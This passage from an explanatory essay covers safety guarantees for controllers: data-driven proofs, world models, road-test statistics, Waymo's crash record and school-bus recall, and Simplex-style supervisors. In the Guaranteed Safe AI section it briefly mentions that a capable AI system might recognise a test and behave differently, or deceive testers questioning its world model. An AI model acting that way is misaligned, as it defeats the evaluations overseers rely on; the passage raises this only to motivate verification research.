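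A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that the data don't supply. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a field of a few hundred articles and sorts the guarantees by the assumption they require: that the plant responds smoothly, that the samples are random and independent, or that the plant has a known structure.

### A limit on how sharply the response can change

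The cosine plant is dangerous because its response changes sharply between neighbouring states. A Lipschitz constant limits how sharply the response can change. If the constant is 2, moving the starting state by some distance moves the next state by at most twice that distance.

With this assumption, the 40 samples are enough for a proof. The largest recorded next state is 0.95·0.975 = 0.926, from the outermost cell centres. No state is more than 0.025 from a cell centre, so from anywhere in the safe set

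|next x| ≤ 0.926 + 2·0.025 = 0.976

The safe set is therefore invariant, and this guarantee is deterministic. But if the checkers can justify only a constant of 3, the bound becomes 1.001 and the same data no longer prove invariance.

The samples can also support richer specifications. For each cell, the checkers list every cell the plant could enter next, which gives a finite map that a model checker can search. The list includes some moves that never happen. From the top cell, 0.95 to 1, the samples and the constant bound the next state between 0.876 and 0.976, so the plant might stay in the top cell. The model checker can't rule out that it stays there forever, although the real loop leaves within two steps. Halving the cell width would let the model checker prove that the plant leaves.

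Halving the width takes few extra samples with one state variable. With four, even the original spacing takes 40⁴ = 2.56 million samples. With twelve, which is usual for a quadrotor (three positions, three angles and their rates of change), it takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, and collecting them at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years. Matching the precision of the one-variable case would take even more samples, because the corners of a four-dimensional cell are twice as far from its centre as the ends of a one-dimensional cell of the same width.

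Finding the constant is the bigger difficulty. Sometimes it can be derived from physics. For example, a heater of known power can warm a room of known size only so fast. If nobody knows the physics, an engineer might estimate the constant from the data as the steepest slope between any two samples. For the cosine plant, this gives 0.95, because all 40 samples lie on a straight line. The true constant is about 127, so an engineer who doubled the estimate to be cautious would still produce an invalid proof that the plant is safe. More samples can raise the estimate but never lower it, so it approaches the true constant from below, and the data don't show how far below it still is. Some plants have no such constant at all, for example a car whose wheels pass from dry road onto ice.

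The checkers must also be able to start the plant in any state they choose, including states close to the unsafe ones. Samari and colleagues therefore consider both this approach and random sampling mainly suitable for simulators. But a simulator is itself a model of the plant, so the guarantee covers only the simulator.

### Random samples and a violation level

The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and others developed, needs no Lipschitz constant. The checkers choose a form for the certificate, such as a quadratic function of the state with adjustable coefficients. A valid certificate must satisfy an inequality at every state. The checkers draw N states at random, observe one step of the plant from each, and use an optimiser to find the coefficients that satisfy the inequality by the widest margin at those states.

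A theorem then limits how often the inequality can fail elsewhere. If

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d)

then, with confidence of at least 1 − β, the inequality fails on at most a fraction ε of the states. Here d is the number of quantities that the optimiser adjusts, and the fraction is weighted by the same probabilities that the checkers used to draw the samples. The theorem assumes that the inequality is convex in the coefficients, which holds for adjustable polynomials but generally not for a neural network that serves as a certificate.

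For a violation level of 1%, β of one in a million and d = 10, the formula gives 200·(13.816 + 10), or 4,764 samples after rounding up. Increasing confidence by lowering β to one in ten billion raises the number only to 6,606. Lowering the violation level has a larger effect. At the original β, a level of 0.1% requires 47,632 samples, and zero would require infinitely many.

The number of state variables affects the formula only through d. A quadratic function of twelve variables has 91 coefficients. The margin is also adjustable, so d is 92 and the checkers need 21,164 samples, compared with 1.7 × 10¹⁹ for the grid.

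In return, they get a weaker conclusion that is easy to misread. A violation level of 1% over states can mean a risk per journey of 0% or 100%, depending on where the violating states are. Suppose the target is 0, the safe set is |x| ≤ 1, and the closed loop follows next x = 0.95x except within 0.01 of the target, where a fault throws x out of the safe set. The faulty region is 1% of the safe set, but every run heads towards the target and reaches that region within 90 steps, so the risk per journey is 100%. If the fault instead affects only states more than 0.99 from the target, the faulty region is still 1% of the safe set, but a run that starts within 0.5 of the target never enters it and has zero risk.

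Samari and colleagues warn against confusing the chance involved in which data the checkers happen to collect with chance events while the plant runs. The checkers can get a risk per journey by making each sample a whole journey, and the result then applies to journeys from the same source.

Independence is a strong requirement too. Each state in a long recording depends on the one before, so the checkers need a fresh start for every sample. Conformal prediction, a related method that turns past prediction errors into error margins, usually relies on the slightly weaker assumption that the order of the samples doesn't matter.

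If the checkers have both random samples and a Lipschitz constant, they can drop the violation level and conclude with confidence 1 − β that no state violates the inequality. But they have to justify the constant, and the number of samples again grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### When two measurements are enough

Knowing what kind of plant it is can replace most of the data. Suppose the checkers know that the one-line plant is linear, so that next x = a·x + b·u, but know neither a nor b. They record a single run of two steps without noise:

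| State x | Command u | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 0.525 | −1 | 0.45125 |

They want to know what happens at x = 1 with the command u = −1, which they never tried. If they multiply the first row by 0.95 and add the second, the state comes to 0.475 + 0.525 = 1 and the command to −1. Because the plant is linear, the next state must be the same combination of the recorded next states:

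0.95·0.525 + 0.45125 = 0.95

Because the system is linear, the controller u = −x takes every x to 0.95x. The loop is therefore safe from every starting point in the safe set, and the checkers never computed a or b.

Jan Willems and colleagues proved the general result, known as the fundamental lemma, in 2005. If the commands in an experiment vary enough, every possible behaviour of a linear plant is a combination of pieces of the recorded behaviour. In the version that Samari and colleagues present, the columns of a matrix X are the recorded states, those of U are the commands, and those of X⁺ are the states one step later. The checkers look for a matrix G such that X·G is the identity matrix. The controller u = U·G·x then gives the closed loop

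next x = X⁺·G·x

In the example, G consists of the two multipliers, 0.95 and 1. The proof methods for known linear plants work on this formula unchanged.

The data vary enough exactly when the matrix of recorded states X, stacked on top of the matrix of recorded commands U, has rank n + m, where n is the number of state variables and m the number of commands. This takes at least n + m recorded steps, so a linear plant with twelve state variables and four commands needs at least 16.

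Records from normal operation can fail this condition however long they are. If the controller u = −x was running the whole time, the data determine only that a − b = 0.95. This is enough to judge that controller but not others, because a plant with a = 1.05 and b = 0.1 would have produced the same records as one with a = 1.95 and b = 1, and a different controller could be safe on one plant and unsafe on the other. To learn more, somebody has to disturb the plant deliberately, which operators of a dangerous plant may refuse to do.

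Real measurements also contain noise. Even if the checkers know a limit on it, many linear plants fit the data, and the checkers have to prove safety for all of them. If the plant isn't linear, the proof doesn't hold, and even a term as small as the friction in the two-car model may matter. Versions of the method exist for some nonlinear plants, such as those with polynomial equations, but the checkers have to know that the plant is of that type.

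Monotonicity is another useful kind of structure. In a monotone plant, a run that starts above another never falls below it. For example, other things being equal, a room that starts warmer than another won't end up colder than it. If the checkers know that the closed loop is monotone, they need only test x = −1 and x = 1. These lead to −0.95 and 0.95, so every start between −1 and 1 must end up between −0.95 and 0.95. The cosine plant fits the data but isn't monotone, so the assumption excludes it.

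In a monotone system, two tests can be enough even with twelve state variables. If the run from the corner where every variable is lowest and the run from the corner where every variable is highest are both in the box after one step, runs from all other starts in the box will be too. Samari and colleagues mention that monotone systems occur in biology, chemical reactions and road traffic. However, adding a controller can make a system non-monotone. For example, a thermostat might react so strongly to a cold room that the room ends up warmer than one that started less cold.

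### Estimating the equations first

The two recorded steps in the example also determine the equations, since 0.5·a = 0.525 gives a = 1.05, and the second row then gives b = 0.1. Engineers have long identified a model from data in this way and then proved something about the model. Samari and colleagues prefer to skip the model where possible, because the mismatch between an identified model and the true plant is hard to quantify. The two approaches differ little for a linear plant with clean data, but identification works well only for certain types of nonlinear plant.

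*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a method that requires a list of mathematical terms including every term in the plant's true equations. The method then uses data to find only the coefficients. In one test, a network has to balance a simulated pendulum upright, and the listed terms are the angle, its sine, the speed and the torque, which make up the textbook pendulum equation without its coefficients.

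The data came from 50 random combinations of a pendulum's state and torque, with an error of up to 0.01 in each measured rate of change. Two networks, each with 50 hidden neurons, were then trained together. One is the controller, and the other computes an energy-like quantity that must fall along every path. The solver dReal checked this condition by dividing the region into smaller and smaller boxes. The condition covers every set of coefficients that fits the noisy data, so the same controller has to stabilise every pendulum those coefficients describe.

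dReal completed the proof for angles of up to 3.14 radians either way and speeds of up to 2 radians per second, apart from a small ball around the upright position, where Hu and colleagues used a separate argument. Convergence is guaranteed from a smaller region inside this range, because a pendulum that starts near the edge could leave the range before the energy-like quantity has fallen far.

More data made the proof harder because the method allows for the total error in the data set. This allowance grows from 0.1 with 50 samples to 0.45 with 1,000, the largest number with a reported proof. Without noise, the same approach stabilised a simulated chaotic system after 300 samples and a magnetically levitated ball after 50.

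The argument for the small ball needs an upper limit on how strongly the closed loop's equations curve there. Hu and colleagues use the largest value they find at densely sampled points, but as with the Lipschitz constant, sampling can miss the true maximum. A verifier could close this gap by bounding the curvature everywhere, because the equations are now an explicit formula. The list of terms is a more serious limitation. All the data came from simulations whose equations contained only terms on the list, so the tests don't show what happens when a real plant has a term missing from it.

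### Does every good controller contain a model?

In all these methods, people supply some knowledge of the controlled system. According to an older claim, any successful controller must itself contain that knowledge. If this is right, safe control without a model is impossible, and people verifying the controller might be able to extract the missing equations from it.

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby stated their claim in the title of a 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They concluded that designers should always build a model of the system before designing a regulator for it. The idea remains influential. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025), for example, starts from it and suggests Daisyworld, an imaginary planet whose flowers regulate its temperature, as a candidate for such a model.

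Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than its title suggests. They define a good regulator as one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Responding to the same state with different actions makes the outcome less predictable if those actions lead to different outcomes, and adds needless complexity if they lead to the same outcome. So the best regulator without needless complexity always responds to a given state with the same action, and Conant and Ashby call this fixed assignment of actions to states a model.

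Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the assignment may give every state the same action, which they don't count as evidence of a model. The same is true of safety in the heated room with a = 0.9, where a controller whose command is stuck at 1 keeps the room safe forever but contains no information about it. John Baez (2016) and John Wentworth (2021) had already criticised the theorem in blog posts.

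*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the original good regulator theorem by redefining "model". Suppose an invariant of the closed loop lies entirely within the acceptable states. For each controller state, an observer can list the plant states that occur with it in the invariant and treat that list as what the controller "believes" about the plant. The paper proves that these beliefs always change consistently as the controller acts and receives measurements, so every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model.

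But the model may be trivial, as Virgo and colleagues' example of a doorstop shows. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. They say that the interpretation depends on the observer as much as on the system, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion about design. Their theorem doesn't help a checker without equations either, because the observer derives the beliefs from the invariant, and finding the invariant was the original problem.

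The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, is a more specific result from control theory. Roughly, a controller that must cancel a lasting disturbance exactly, even if the plant differs a little from its description, has to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Suppose a draught adds 0.01 to x at every step. Under u = −x, the closed loop becomes next x = 0.95x + 0.01, and x settles at 0.2 instead of 0. To remove this error, the controller can keep a running total s, add a tenth of x to it at each step, and use u = −x − s. The total settles at 0.1, which exactly offsets the draught, and x returns to 0. The running total is a small model of a constant disturbance because it stays constant when x is 0.

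The total is not a model of the room, though, and safety didn't require it. With or without the total, x at rest is well inside the safe set, and the simple controller always keeps it there. Virgo and colleagues add that the principle also depends on strong assumptions.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues have a better argument, but it applies to a different kind of controller. Their agent chooses actions to achieve a given goal, and it must do well on many goals, including long sequences of sub-goals. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current state, and each action in that state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P.

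They prove that anyone who can question such an agent can recover these probabilities from its choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The questioner offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as opening the door at most 30 times in 100 attempts or opening it more than 30 times, and sees which one it pursues. By changing the 30 and watching where the choice switches, the questioner can estimate the probability. If the agent handles goals with up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible, the error of the estimate is at most

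√(2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)))

For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most 7.5 percentage points. In a test with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This happened even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, to random behaviour and to less general agents.

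The theorem doesn't show that safe control requires a model. It doesn't apply to a cruise controller, which has one built-in task and can't pursue other goals on request. Richens and colleagues also prove a converse for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

A recovered model may also be too inaccurate for a safety proof. With the same n and δ, its estimate for an event with a probability of 1%, such as a brake failure, can be off by up to 1.5 percentage points, so the model could give the event a probability of zero. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent need not have learned such rare events at all. The recovered model is therefore likely to be wrong in the same places as the agent, and a proof based on it could miss the situations that the agent handles badly.

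The recovered model is also not mechanistic, since it gives the probability of what happens next but not the cause. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for anything from equations of motion to systems that generate video.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for proofs of this kind depends on a world model, which predicts the effects of a system's actions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of powerful AI systems provide this model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The cruise control proof has the same structure, but its world model is a few equations for two cars, whereas a general AI system's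 might have to cover laboratories, markets and people.

The argument for the plan is that tests find failures only in situations somebody thought to try, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently. A proof would cover every situation in the world model. A powerful AI system could search for the proof, and people wouldn't need to trust that system because a small, simple program could check the result.

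The main objection is that nobody can validate the world model. The cosine plant shows that observations alone can't establish that the model is right between data points. Richens and colleagues add the practical worry that AI systems trained without explicit models may gain capabilities faster than people learn to model the environments where they act. They note that AI systems already make successful predictions in fields that people can't yet model.

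They propose extracting the world model from the AI system itself, whose model should improve as the system becomes more capable. But this approach has the same difficulty with rare events. It also requires somebody to establish how well the system performs in the real environment, and to be confident that the system answers the questions honestly, even though it might deceive its testers.

The model doesn't have to be exact. The proof for the heated room works for any a from 0 to 0.9, and Hu and colleagues' proof covers every pendulum that fits their data. A world model can likewise allow a range of possibilities wide enough that people are confident it includes the truth, but the wider the range, the fewer systems anyone can prove safe. The range must also cover the ways the real system might differ from the model, because varying the coefficients can't make up for a missing term.

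Developers can also have the system compare the model's predictions with measurements as it runs, and switch to a safe fallback when they disagree. This helps if the disagreement appears early enough and a safe fallback exists. Pulling over is often a safe fallback for a car, but no fallback can recall a message that has already reached a million people.

The objection in its general form is also too strong, because it would apply to every closed-loop proof. All such proofs rely on a plant model that finite data can't fully confirm, yet engineers have good reason to trust Newton's laws for a pendulum, because centuries of varied experiments support them and show which terms to expect. The plan is therefore most credible for machines whose relevant physics is well understood. A world model for a general-purpose AI system would need equally reliable laws for how people and institutions respond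 to the system, and nobody has them.

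## How much safety can testing establish?

People can run a system and count its failures even when nobody has trustworthy equations for it. A test covers the sensors, software and machinery together, and nobody needs to understand why they work. But a test without failures shows only that failures are rare, and the length of the test limits how low a failure rate it can establish.

### Miles without a failure

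Suppose a car has a probability p of causing a death in each mile, independently of every other mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If n is large enough to make this 5%, a car with a rate of p or worse has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. After a clean test, its owner can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. For any other confidence level C, setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C gives

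n = −ln(1 − C)/p

At 95% confidence, n is about 3/p, because −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. Raising the confidence to 99% makes the test only about 50% longer, but halving p doubles its length. The scenario approach had the same pattern.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide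 enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Aviation engineers often set a harder target, requiring that a flight-critical function fail at most once in a billion hours. Showing this with a failure-free test would take about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no statistical method avoids the need for this much testing. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from faults already found and fixed, also need too much testing.

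Testing redundant programs separately doesn't establish how often they will fail together. Suppose two teams write the same program separately and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But two teams can easily get the same difficult case wrong, and if just 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, the pair fails once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at such low failure rates.

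### When the count doesn't count

The formula assumes that all n miles test the same system. Strictly, every software update resets the count to zero, because a new version can contain new faults. Developers usually have good reason to believe that an update resembles the old version and improves on it, but that reason comes from evidence other than the miles driven.

The test conditions must also match the conditions of use. Suppose a car kills someone once per million miles on snow and never on dry roads, and 2% of the miles in its intended region are snowy. Its overall rate is 2 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human figure, but no amount of testing in Phoenix, where it almost never snows, would reveal the problem.

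It is harder to notice when tests are not independent. A simulator can produce a million drives by slightly varying ten scenarios, but these are much closer to ten independent tests than to a million. Similarly, drives by a thousand robotaxis running the same software on the same foggy morning are not independent, because a fault triggered by fog would affect many of them at once.

### Starting from a reasoned belief

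Engineers usually know something about a car before its road test begins. They may have reviewed the design, run simulations or proved something about the braking. Bayesian inference can include this evidence in a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and then update those probabilities as the test goes on. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and a favourable one can make almost any car look safe.

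Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues introduced in 2011, asks for much less. The engineers might state only that they are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most some small number ε. The method then takes the least favourable prior that agrees with this statement. To find out how confident they can be that the rate is at most a larger number p, it puts the whole 90% exactly at ε, and the remaining 10% just above p, where a bad car is most likely to pass. With θ for the initial confidence, the confidence after n clean miles is

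θ·e^(−εn) / (θ·e^(−εn) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn))

Let p be the human death rate and ε a tenth of it. If θ is 90%, the confidence reaches 95% after 76 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the first formula. If θ is 50%, it takes 300 million miles. The 95% in the first formula limits how often a bad car would pass, while the 95% here is the probability that this car is good.

If the engineers believe only that the car meets the target (ε = p), the exponentials cancel and the confidence stays at θ no matter how many miles it drives without failure. Failure-free miles raise confidence only if there is reason to think the car may be much better than the target. A proof can provide that reason because it supports a failure rate of zero, subject to doubts about its plant model. With ε = 0 and θ = 90%, 69 million failure-free miles are enough.

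Engineers still have to justify the starting confidence of 90%. If they can justify only 50%, a test of 69 million miles raises it to just 68%. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood finds that the levels of reliability people can scientifically justify for software in general are "relatively modest".

### Looking for failures on purpose

Most test miles are uneventful, so engineers looking for faults focus their tests on conditions likely to cause failures. Falsification does this with a robustness score, which measures how far a run stays from violating the specification. For a requirement that must always hold, such as a minimum gap, the score is the smallest margin during the run, and a negative score means the run violated the requirement.

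The rule-based cruise controller whose rules had no gaps or conflicts is a good target for the search program. Suppose its car is travelling at 30 metres per second and starts braking at 8 metres per second squared when it is 30 metres behind a car moving at constant speed. The score is that 30 metres minus the distance the controller's car gains on the other while slowing to the other car's speed. The score is 28.4 metres if the other car is moving at 25 metres per second, 15.9 at 15, and 5 at 10. None of these runs ends in a crash, but because the score is falling, the program tries slower cars. At 5 metres per second the score is −9.1 metres, and the program has found a collision.

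A real search varies many things at once, such as the other car's speed at every second. It also needs scores that fall as it approaches a failure. The network from the distillation example gave the wrong command only when x was between 0.98 and 0.99. Runs that start just outside this band show no sign of the fault, so a guided search could easily miss it.

Falsification may also return an absurd scenario, such as a driver who alternates between full throttle and full braking ten times in a row. Adaptive stress testing looks for more likely failures. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues first used it in 2015 on the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. At each step of a simulated encounter, the search chooses random influences such as sensor noise or a pilot's response. It is penalized for unlikely choices and for ending the encounter without a near collision. These penalties steer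 the search toward the most probable sequence that ends in a near collision.

These two methods find failures but don't estimate a failure rate. If a falsifier produces 40 crashes in 1,000 runs, the 4% mostly reflects how well it steered the runs toward crashes. If it produces none, the controller may be safe or the search may be poor. Adaptive stress testing can assign a probability to each failure sequence it finds, but it may have missed thousands of others.

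### Making rare events common and correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates a controller's crash rate. Suppose that in a simulator the car ahead makes an emergency stop in one drive in 100,000, and that the controller crashes in a fifth of those drives and in no others. The true rate is 2 crashes per million drives, so ordinary simulation would take 500,000 drives, on average, to produce one crash.

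The tester can instead make the emergency stop happen in half of all simulated drives. That is 50,000 times its real rate, so each crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. Out of 1,000 simulated drives, about 500 contain an emergency stop and about 100 end in a crash. The estimated real crash rate is therefore 100/50,000 = 0.002 per 1,000 drives, or 2 per million, with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need 56 million drives for the same precision.

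The tester has to know which events to make more common. Suppose there is also a mattress on the road in one drive in 100,000, and the controller always hits it. The true rate is then 12 per million. But there is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 drives includes a mattress, in which case the estimate stays at 2 per million and the error still appears to be about 10%. Falsification can help by finding crashes that reveal other events to make more common.

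In real traffic, danger usually comes from several drivers' actions combined, so it is hard to choose events by hand. Shuo Feng and colleagues (2023) therefore trained the simulated drivers around the test car to decide when to do something dangerous. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this because almost every moment in traffic is uneventful and gives the drivers nothing to learn from. Their dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones. The method also records how much more likely it has made each dangerous manoeuvre and reduces the weight of the resulting crashes accordingly. The researchers tested a real car on tracks with simulated traffic around it and reported that the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

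That speed-up is relative to ordinary testing in the same simulated traffic, so it doesn't show that the traffic is realistic. If real drivers make emergency stops ten times as often as simulated ones, an importance-sampling estimate based on the simulated drivers will be ten times too low, however many drives it uses. When falsification finds a crash, engineers can often replay it on a test track and discard it if it isn't real, but nothing alerts them to crashes that the simulator can't produce. If the simulator contains no mattresses, both methods will miss crashes involving them.

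### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the largest public record of driving without a human at the wheel. Its cars had covered 271.3 million such miles by the end of June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, excluding freeways. These are the main types of crash in which somebody reported an injury:

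| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Overall, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The totals imply about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. The 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%, if we treat the human rate as exact and count only chance variation. The reduction is 95% for crashes with a serious injury or a death, but this implies only about 3 crashes against an expected 58, so the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

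Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Those miles also combine many versions of the software, so they are a better measure of the service's effect so far than of the current version's safety.

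Much of the criticism concerns who did the research. Gizmodo reports that, according to Bloomberg, Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research the company highlights. Waymo answers that the papers were peer-reviewed and that anyone can download the data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, now provides an outside analysis of the crash reports that the companies had to file with the US government between July 2021 and December 2024.

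Companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people often don't report crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with a nonfatal injury, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

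The results for particular types of crash vary more. Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle at 0.09 times the human rate (0.02 to 0.37). Other vehicles ran into the back of them at 0.60 times the human rate, but the interval of 0.35 to 1.03 just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Waymo's cars had crashes with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's longer record shows a clear reduction in crashes with cyclists. There were no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles, so this is very little evidence about the rate of fatal crashes.

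The study's analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote its own crash reports. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements about the descriptions were subjective. The human rate for San Francisco covers a wider region than Waymo drove in. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, although an empty car can still injure people outside it. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

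Waymo estimates that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and its own injury comparison adjusts for them. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 74%. That is still large, and the two analyses handle unreported crashes quite differently, so underreporting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on ordinary streets in these cities.

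The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Gizmodo also notes that until November 2025 Waymo drove mostly in cities, while about a quarter of human driving is on highways and freeways. The comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, which makes it fairer but means it can't show how safe the cars are there. None of the cities gets much snow. The results don't carry over to Waymo's competitors either. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This works for every company that files reports, but a company could have a reassuring mix and still crash too often.

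Another dispute is about which human drivers to compare the cars with. The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argues for comparing the cars with a careful and competent driver. This would be a harder test, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate is difficult to calculate. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and add that beating the human crash rate doesn't by itself make a deployment safe.

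### School buses

In American cities, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arms are out, because children may be crossing. During the 2025 school year, cameras on buses in Austin and Atlanta recorded Waymo cars that stopped and then drove on while the signals were still active. In one Austin case, a student was crossing the street. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall of the software in more than 3,000 cars.

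*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the recall documents on the cause. Waymo had designed the system to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While waiting for a bus, the software could determine that the car was in the way and should move on. The fault lay in how the system chose between two sensible aims, stopping for a school bus and not obstructing one.

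Waymo reported no collisions from this fault, so it couldn't show up in the crash figures. Even if one of the cars had injured a child, the table would list 8 pedestrian crashes instead of 7, and the reduction would be 91% instead of 93%. An average crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles can be low even if the cars respond dangerously to a rare situation.

Waymo finished installing a correction in November, but the violations continued. By late January 2026, Austin's school district had documented 23 and Atlanta's had recorded nine, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on one of the later cases, which had a different immediate cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin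 stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, because the system on the road also includes the remote assistant.

Later in 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, began examining whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times, in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

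By the formula for clean tests, Waymo would need about 30,000 school bus encounters in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars drive on illegally in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars met thousands of school buses a week. At 3,000 a week, the test would take ten weeks, far less than any test of the death rate. The software and the remote assistants' procedures would have to stay the same throughout, and somebody would have to check every encounter. A lack of citations since March is weaker evidence, because the police don't see every violation and few school buses run in the summer holidays.

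## Can a simple supervisor bound a controller that cannot be verified?

Every update to a car's driving software weakens the evidence from earlier tests, and a network with millions of weights may be too large to verify. A supervisor can avoid both problems. It checks each command the controller sends to the plant and replaces any that could make an accident unavoidable. The supervisor's safety proof covers every command the controller could send, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof.

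Clipping the commands was enough for the heated room with a = 0.9. If a plant doesn't settle by itself, the supervisor also has to use the plant's state, and the hard part is deciding when to override the controller.

### An untrusted controller and a trusted backup

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. A high-performance controller that nobody has to trust normally runs the plant, while a simpler backup stands by and a switch selects which one is in control. The backup needn't do everything the main controller can. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time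 Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

A supervisor must intervene while the backup controller can still keep the state safe. In the one-line plant with a = 1.12, the backup always applies the strongest correction, which works only if |x| is at most 0.833. If x is 0.8 and the network outputs 1, the next state is 0.896 + 0.1 = 0.996. This is still safe, so a supervisor that only checked for unsafe states would allow the command. One step later, even the strongest correction leaves x at 1.016, outside the safe set.

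The switch therefore needs a smaller set S, which contains no unsafe states and which the plant never leaves while the backup is in control. With F(x, u) for the state that follows x under the command u, the rule is

if F(x, u) is in S, pass the network's command u; otherwise use the backup's command

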